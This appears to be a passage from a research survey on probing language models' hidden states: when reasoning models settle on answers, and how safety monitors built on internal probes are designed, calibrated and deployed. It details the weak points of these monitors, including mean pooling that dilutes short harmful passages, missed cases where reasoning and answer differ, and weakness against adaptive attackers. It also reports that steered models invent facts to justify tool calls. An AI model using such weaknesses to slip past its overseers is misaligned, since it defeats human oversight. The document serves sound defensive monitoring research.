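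Under steering, Qwen's reasoning often justified the new action. Two language models compared each steered answer with the original, and they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool on When2Call. In 53, the steered answer invented facts, settings or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. For example, one user wrote "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it could not play the song, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

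This example also shows that the direction is hard to interpret, because a push towards "a suitable tool is available" could produce the same behaviour as a push towards "call a tool". Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, favour the first kind of interpretation for similar results on yes-or-no questions. They think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer, and that an observer can infer the answer from those concepts.

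The experiments covered five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Just before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 on anachronism detection, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where most of the models benefited more from reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than a random push of the same size, but it had little success in the one reasoning model tested.

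In the same paper, Cox and colleagues ran a simpler test that is more informative about overwriting. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or an altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model.

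On the anachronism task, the answer was almost perfectly readable in advance and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it, yet they often followed contrary text in the output prefix. This is good evidence that an early assessment can fail to determine the final answer, but it doesn't show how often a model's own unaltered reasoning overrides one. Probing after the misleading text would show whether the original answer was still readable there.

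### Answers that settle partway through

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when an answer settles by interrupting the model. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the probability of its preferred answer. Let p_i be this probability after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase,

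i* = argmax (p_i − p_(i−1))

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled abruptly. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes preferred an answer that it later abandoned, giving it an average probability of 0.69. The model can therefore favour an answer strongly early on and still change it. However, the group excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and questions where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This selection favours cases where the answer forms during the reasoning.

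In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout the reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, probe accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

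In another case, the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90%. When the model began reasoning about the difference between the versions, the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Here the model's own output displaced an earlier assessment and corrected it.

Boppana and colleagues used a probe that combines hidden states from all positions so far. Linear probes on a single token's state did little better than chance. The model's answer might therefore appear lost if a monitor reads only the newest state, even though it is readable from the earlier states.

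A preliminary study by Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*, also looked for early leanings that reasoning later reverses. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to examine six of the ten runs that correctly ended in "drive". In five of the six, the second model read "walk" from the hidden states immediately before the recommendation. Qwen3-8B may have switched to "drive" very late, or the second model may have detected the obvious option rather than the decision, and six runs are too few to tell which.

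Text written after the boundary can change the answer, but it usually has little effect. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. They removed everything after the boundary for the early changes and kept the full text for the late ones.

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged: before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
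| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours the later text, because the correct working before the boundary remained in the context. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so later errors can still change a settled answer.

### The next option and the final answer

When a model reasons about several options, it names some of them. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must carry the information needed to produce that name. If that name is also the final answer, a probe that predicts the answer from this hidden state may be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision.

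Han and colleagues separated these two signals with their candidate puzzles, 98.7% of which Qwen3.5-4B solved with written reasoning. Every candidate plays the same role in a puzzle, and the group used only correct solutions. They applied two probes of the same type to the same hidden state, just before the first wrong name. One probe predicted the next candidate mentioned, and the other predicted the final answer. If the solution is Cleo and the model is about to write "Ben", the first probe should predict Ben and the second should predict Cleo.

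The two tasks have different guessing rates. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned to exclude the right one could guess it 1/(K − 1) of the time. The study therefore subtracts the appropriate guessing rate from each accuracy and compares what remains:

| Model | Next mention (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Difference after subtracting guessing |
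|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |

Both models' states strongly indicated the next candidate but gave almost no indication of the final answer. For Qwen, the result was similar at every layer tested from 20 to 32, the last layer. At layer 16, neither the next candidate nor the final answer was readable.

The group also tracked the final answer around the point where the model first writes it in its conclusion:

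| Position | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | .182 |
| 4 tokens before | .393 |
| 1 token before | .857 |
| 2 tokens after | .389 |

Probe accuracy falls by more than half within three tokens, but the model cannot have lost the answer, because the answer is now in its own text. The simplest explanation is that the probe was detecting the upcoming word, and once the model has written that word, the hidden state carries information about the words that follow. A researcher who took the first reading one token before the answer would see a steep decline and might conclude that writing the answer had erased it.

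The same problem can affect any series of readings that starts just before an informative word, such as "Yes", "No" or the "Sorry" of a refusal. The first-token logits in the 2024 study of vision-language models are taken just before such a word. The upcoming word can't fully explain that result, because the probe also flagged many harmful requests that LLaVA went on to answer. It also can't explain the peak at answer tokens in factual questions, because that peak comes after the answer.

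The probe's low score for the final answer, .221, does not prove that the information was absent from Qwen's states. When Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to those states, the probe's accuracy was .975 at full strength and .249 at one thirtieth of that strength. The score without the added signal is lower than both, so any natural signal of the same form must be very weak. But the model might encode the answer in another form that this probe can't read.

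An exploratory experiment replaced Qwen's layer-20 state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

### When the final answer is easier to read

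In Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, Han and colleagues found the opposite. They applied probes throughout the model's reasoning on MMLU questions, at points where the next option it mentioned differed from its final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the next option was 23 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate than that baseline.

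The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option, at 40 points above the same baseline. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking what Qwen would say rather than which answer was correct.

The two settings differ in too many ways to show what reversed the order:

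| | Final answer barely readable | Final answer more readable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B, thinking disabled | Qwen3-8B, thinking enabled |
| Questions | Invented puzzles | MMLU |
| Positions | Just before the first wrong candidate | Throughout the reasoning, where the next option is not the final answer |
| Probe input | One hidden state | Hidden states from all positions so far |
| Answers included | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

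The model may be less likely to form an early answer on the puzzles than on MMLU questions, many of which need only recall. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on the puzzles without written reasoning, so it may not have worked out the answer when it first named a wrong candidate.

On MMLU, the next option is also harder to predict than the final answer, because it changes during a run while the final answer stays the same. A predictor limited to one letter per question could be right every time about the final answer, but at most 57.7% of the time about the next option. The gap between 23 and 63 points therefore does not measure how much information the model holds about each.

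The group tried to test both models on both tasks with the same type of probe, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles, so only the MMLU results were usable. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the final answer more strongly than the next option, by 36 points at layer 19. This result is exploratory, but if it holds, the order can reverse without a change of model. The questions, thinking mode, positions and probe all remain possible causes of the reversal.

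### Decodability and commitment

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a hidden state. Commitment is a claim about the future, namely that the model will keep its present answer as it continues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured commitment from the model's own probabilities, without a probe. (This is not the group behind Any-Depth Alignment or the snowballing study.) They gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token t they calculated

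δ_t = log p(yes | text so far) − log p(no | text so far)

where p is the probability of continuing with a set wording of that verdict. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and never switched sides afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared in the text, depending on the version of the task. Some of these commitments were to wrong answers.

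This definition depends on what happens later, so a monitor can't apply it during an answer. It also describes only the text the model actually wrote. Steering changed δ but did not reliably change the verdict, so even a measure taken from the model's own probabilities may not identify what controls the output. With probes, the gap between measurement and control can be wider. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode the carried digits in a model's additions, but replacing the activations never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs.

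Sampling many continuations from the same point would measure commitment more directly. If 95 out of 100 end in "yes", the model rarely reaches another answer from there. Inserting a false step at that point would test whether the answer also holds up against text the model would rarely write itself. The anachronism answers often changed after such insertions, although a probe could predict them almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

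## When a safety monitor should read internal states

Researchers can work out afterwards when a model settled on its answer, but a safety monitor has to act while the model is still writing. The monitor can read the hidden states once before the answer, at every token, at a few chosen points, or over the whole sequence. These designs differ in what they can detect and in how much text the user sees before the monitor acts.

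| Design | Text released before it acts | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the answer | None or almost none | One reading per request |
| At every token | The tokens needed to push the score over the threshold, plus one or more that the software has already scheduled | One reading per token |
| At chosen points | Up to the distance between two points | A few extra tokens through the model, or a search for the right word |
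| Over the whole sequence | Everything, unless the software holds the answer back | One combined score, plus the delay if it does |

### One reading before the answer

A probe on the prompt can catch a harmful request before the model writes anything, so the request can be blocked without releasing any of the answer. The probe can't detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet. At best, it can estimate how often the model gets similar questions wrong. The probe's position in the prompt also matters, since Doda found that probes at the last prompt token can miss evidence of harm that is readable at earlier tokens.

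A reading of the prompt is also highly reproducible. On a graphics processor (GPU), the rounding of arithmetic results can depend on how many requests the software handles together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same examples with different batch sizes and number formats to measure how often a probe's verdict changed. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, using hidden states from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, compared with 2.8% at the 20th generated token.

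Most of the later verdict changes happened because the model had written something different. At the 20th token, the two runs' verdicts differed in 0.15% of cases where their tokens matched at every recorded position, and in 12.9% of cases where they did not. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size led to different tokens in 25% of cases by that point. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size affected no tokens or verdicts.

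The changes went about equally in both directions, so the probes' AUC hardly moved. Average scores would therefore hide the problem that the same request might pass one time and trigger an alarm another. Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on the batch size, or running the generated text through the model again under fixed settings before probing. The tasks were easier than safety monitoring, where more cases may lie close to the threshold.

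The study also provides some evidence on overwriting. Sentiment and spam are properties of the prompt, and Khatri trained a new probe for each position. Among examples with matching text, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the end of the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th generated token. The property therefore became harder to read, at least in the final layer, which is most closely tied to the next word.

### A reading at every token

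A monitor that reads every token can respond soon after harmful text begins. Using a linear probe for this adds little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

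The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a probe wrongly flags a harmless token 0.1% of the time. Over 500 independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

To keep the rate for the whole answer at 0.1%, each reading could be wrong only about once in 500,000 times.

Readings from neighbouring tokens are not independent, because the tokens share most of their context. In an extreme case, an answer might consist of 20 blocks of 25 tokens, with identical readings within each block. The answer would then have only 20 separate chances of a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate per answer would be 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Answers would still average half a false reading each, but the false readings would be concentrated in fewer answers.

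Developers can control the false alarm rate without knowing how the readings are correlated. They can run the monitor on many harmless answers, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 0.1% of the answers exceed. The rate then applies to whole answers, but only if real traffic resembles the test answers in length and content. Estimating it takes a lot of data, since only ten of 10,000 harmless answers would lie above the threshold. The threshold will also be higher than one chosen for single tokens, so the monitor may miss a brief or weak sign of harm. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated on whole conversations in this way, allowing each classifier to flag 0.1% of a collection of real ones.

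Training raises a related problem, because the labels also describe whole exchanges. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z_t, and weight the training loss at each position by

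w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / ∑ exp(z_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Positions with low scores count for almost nothing, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large one.

This kind of probe is trained to respond once harm appears, so a score that starts low and rises during the answer is expected. The rise is not evidence that the model has recovered an assessment it had lost.

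How quickly a monitor can stop an answer depends on the software running the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes on live models but includes no trained probes. An inline probe runs before the model produces the next token and can stop the answer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without slowing it down, but can only observe. On vLLM, a widely used system for serving models, at least one more token usually appears after an inline probe is triggered, because the next step is already under way. In a demonstration, even a probe that read only the prompt let one token through, a line break.

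In a test on a laptop, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to each token from GPT-2, or about 2.7% of the time the model took to produce it. Khatri has not measured the added time on a GPU, where the share would probably be larger because the model runs much faster. When Khatri tested an asynchronous probe that took about twice as long as the model took to write a token, the library had to either skip roughly half of the readings or cut the model's speed by more than half.

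### A score over the whole sequence

A monitor can combine, or pool, its readings into one score. Let p_t be the probe's score at token t and n the number of tokens. The three simplest rules are

mean = (1/n) ∑ p_t

maximum = the largest p_t

running average: s_t = λs_(t−1) + (1 − λ)p_t

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the average respond more slowly. The mean gives the final score only once the sequence is complete. A monitor can update the other two at every token and act as soon as they cross a threshold.

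Suppose a 500-token answer contains ten dangerous tokens in a row. The probe scores each of these 0.9 and every other token 0.05. The mean is 0.067, barely higher than for a harmless answer. The maximum is 0.9, but a single stray reading in a harmless answer could produce the same value. With λ = 0.9, a stray reading raises the running average only to 0.135, while the dangerous passage takes it past 0.5 at the eighth token. With λ = 0.5, the average passes 0.5 at the second dangerous token, but a stray reading raises it to 0.475. The slower average is less sensitive to noise but releases six more dangerous tokens before passing 0.5.

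In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes that read only the prompt. One probe used the highest value that the running average reached, with λ set to 0.5. It detected requests about biological weapons better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. A probe that used the mean did worse than a classifier that used 0.6% as much, because averaging over a long prompt can dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage.

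If the user sees the answer as the model writes it, a monitor that scores only the complete answer can't stop the user from seeing harmful text. With a reasoning model, the monitor can score the reasoning before the answer begins. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, did this with seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their probes used the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful.

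Probes had an average AUC of 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling, and 0.720 when they read only the last token. Language models that read the reasoning as text had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.88. The last-token probe's score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so its classification depended heavily on where the reasoning stopped.

Part of the last-token probe's weakness seems to come from its training. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the probes on harmful and harmless texts inside a fixed question, the last-token probe averaged about 0.71 and the maximum about 0.92. When they trained the probes on the models' own reasoning, the averages rose to about 0.86 and 0.96. The gap halved when the last-token probe was trained on the kind of position where it would later be used.

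The best time to read internal states also depended on what the probe was predicting. Predictions of harmful answers improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while predictions of mistakes in mathematics were almost as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also recorded the score at every token, which they call a probe trajectory. They trained a second classifier on features of this curve, such as its trend, volatility and final value. They tested the probes on 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the pooled probe's AUC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised AUC by 0.217 on average.

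Some of this improvement may come from correcting probes that ranked cases the wrong way round. On one test set, the pooled probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUC of 0.307, and reversing its scores would have given 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802 without training on that data, so the shape of the curve probably helped too. Neither method was reliable when the reasoning and the answer differed in harmfulness, which happened in 3–12% of cases. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, each detected only about 40% of these cases.

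Maximum pooling did much worse in Doda's study, where the probe fired on at least one position in every harmless test prompt. But Doda had trained the probe only at the last token and then applied it to other positions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues included the maximum in the training. Their probe turns each hidden state into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value for each entry in the list across all positions, and makes its prediction from those values. It can therefore learn what the largest values look like in harmless text.

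Training with the maximum is not enough if real inputs are much longer than the training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set all the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

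| Pooling rule | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The mean missed nearly all the harmful requests because each was a tiny part of its prompt. The sum of maxima missed none, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. If readings were independent, that rise would mean a long prompt offered about 150 times as many chances of an error as a short one. Taking weighted averages over ten tokens and then using the highest kept both misses and false alarms low. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times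 as much. The first two rows use linear probes and the others use small neural networks, so the pooling rule may not account for all of the differences.

### Readings at chosen points

A monitor that reads internal states at a few well-chosen points has fewer chances to raise a false alarm than one that reads them at every token. If it checks a 500-token answer every 25 tokens and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 2%, even if the readings are independent. However, up to 25 tokens of harmful text can appear before the next check.

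The points at which the monitor reads must also suit the property it is checking for. For a wrong fact, such as the wrong capital city, the best place to read is the words that state the answer. The end of the first sentence is easier to find, though the error may come later. At either point, the user may already have seen the mistake, but software that released text one sentence late could remove it before anyone read it.

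To check for harmful text, a monitor can insert the assistant's role marker into a copy of the conversation and read the internal state there. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues instead ended the prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the hidden state at the question's last token. This worked about as well as the running average. They roughly estimated that it took 3% as much compute as running the main model, compared with 0.1% for the running average, because the model had to process the added question.

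Undercurrent lets an operator choose in advance to read internal states at the first generated token or over a range of later ones, but not specifically at the last, because the last token can't be identified until the answer ends.

Reading internal states later doesn't always help. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 competition problems. On 38% of them, the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit. Probes trained at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens predicted which runs would reach the limit with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62, and later probes did no better than earlier ones. A monitor that ended runs based on these probes would also end many that were going to succeed.

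### Probes in production

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a probe to decide which exchanges need a closer look. A linear probe reads every token, and the software keeps a running average of its scores. If the average crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

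The group tested this for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, which cleared about 99% of it, so the whole system flagged only 0.05% of requests. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually led to extra computation rather than a refusal. The system used about one fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran a large classifier on everything.

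The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. Tests by people trying to get past the system are more informative about missed harm. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness, and no single method produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. This was the best result of the four systems the group compared.

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in Gemini, using the findings of Kramár and colleagues. The probes in that study read only the user's input. They pool over every position in the prompt and classify it before the model answers, which combines two of the designs. The researchers also tested a system that accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or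 the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combined system could outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

The threshold also reflects how a developer weighs false alarms against missed harm. Anthropic says it gave the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than it used for earlier models, so a request has to look more clearly safe to get through. As a result, the classifiers miss less harm but block more legitimate work. These classifiers may or may not use probes.

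### Matching the reading to the risk

The right pooling rule also depends on the risk. Signs of harmful instructions can last for many tokens, so a running average loses little by responding slowly. When a model makes up a fact, its uncertainty peaks at the first false token and fades almost at once, so heavy smoothing could remove the signal. A changed decision is even harder to detect, because the monitor has to compare readings over time. What a fixed probe's direction represents can reverse during a conversation, so the probe's score may change even when the model's decision has not.

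| Risk | Most suitable reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Before the answer, pooled over the whole prompt, with further checks as the model writes | The first reading can't show whether the model will comply |
| Wrong fact | At the words that state the answer, or at the end of the first sentence | The user may already have seen the error |
| Error begun mid-answer | At every token, with little smoothing and a threshold calibrated on whole answers | Brief signals are hard to tell from noise |
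| Changed decision | Before the reasoning and repeatedly during it, with probes trained on the model's own reasoning | A change in wording can look like a change of decision |
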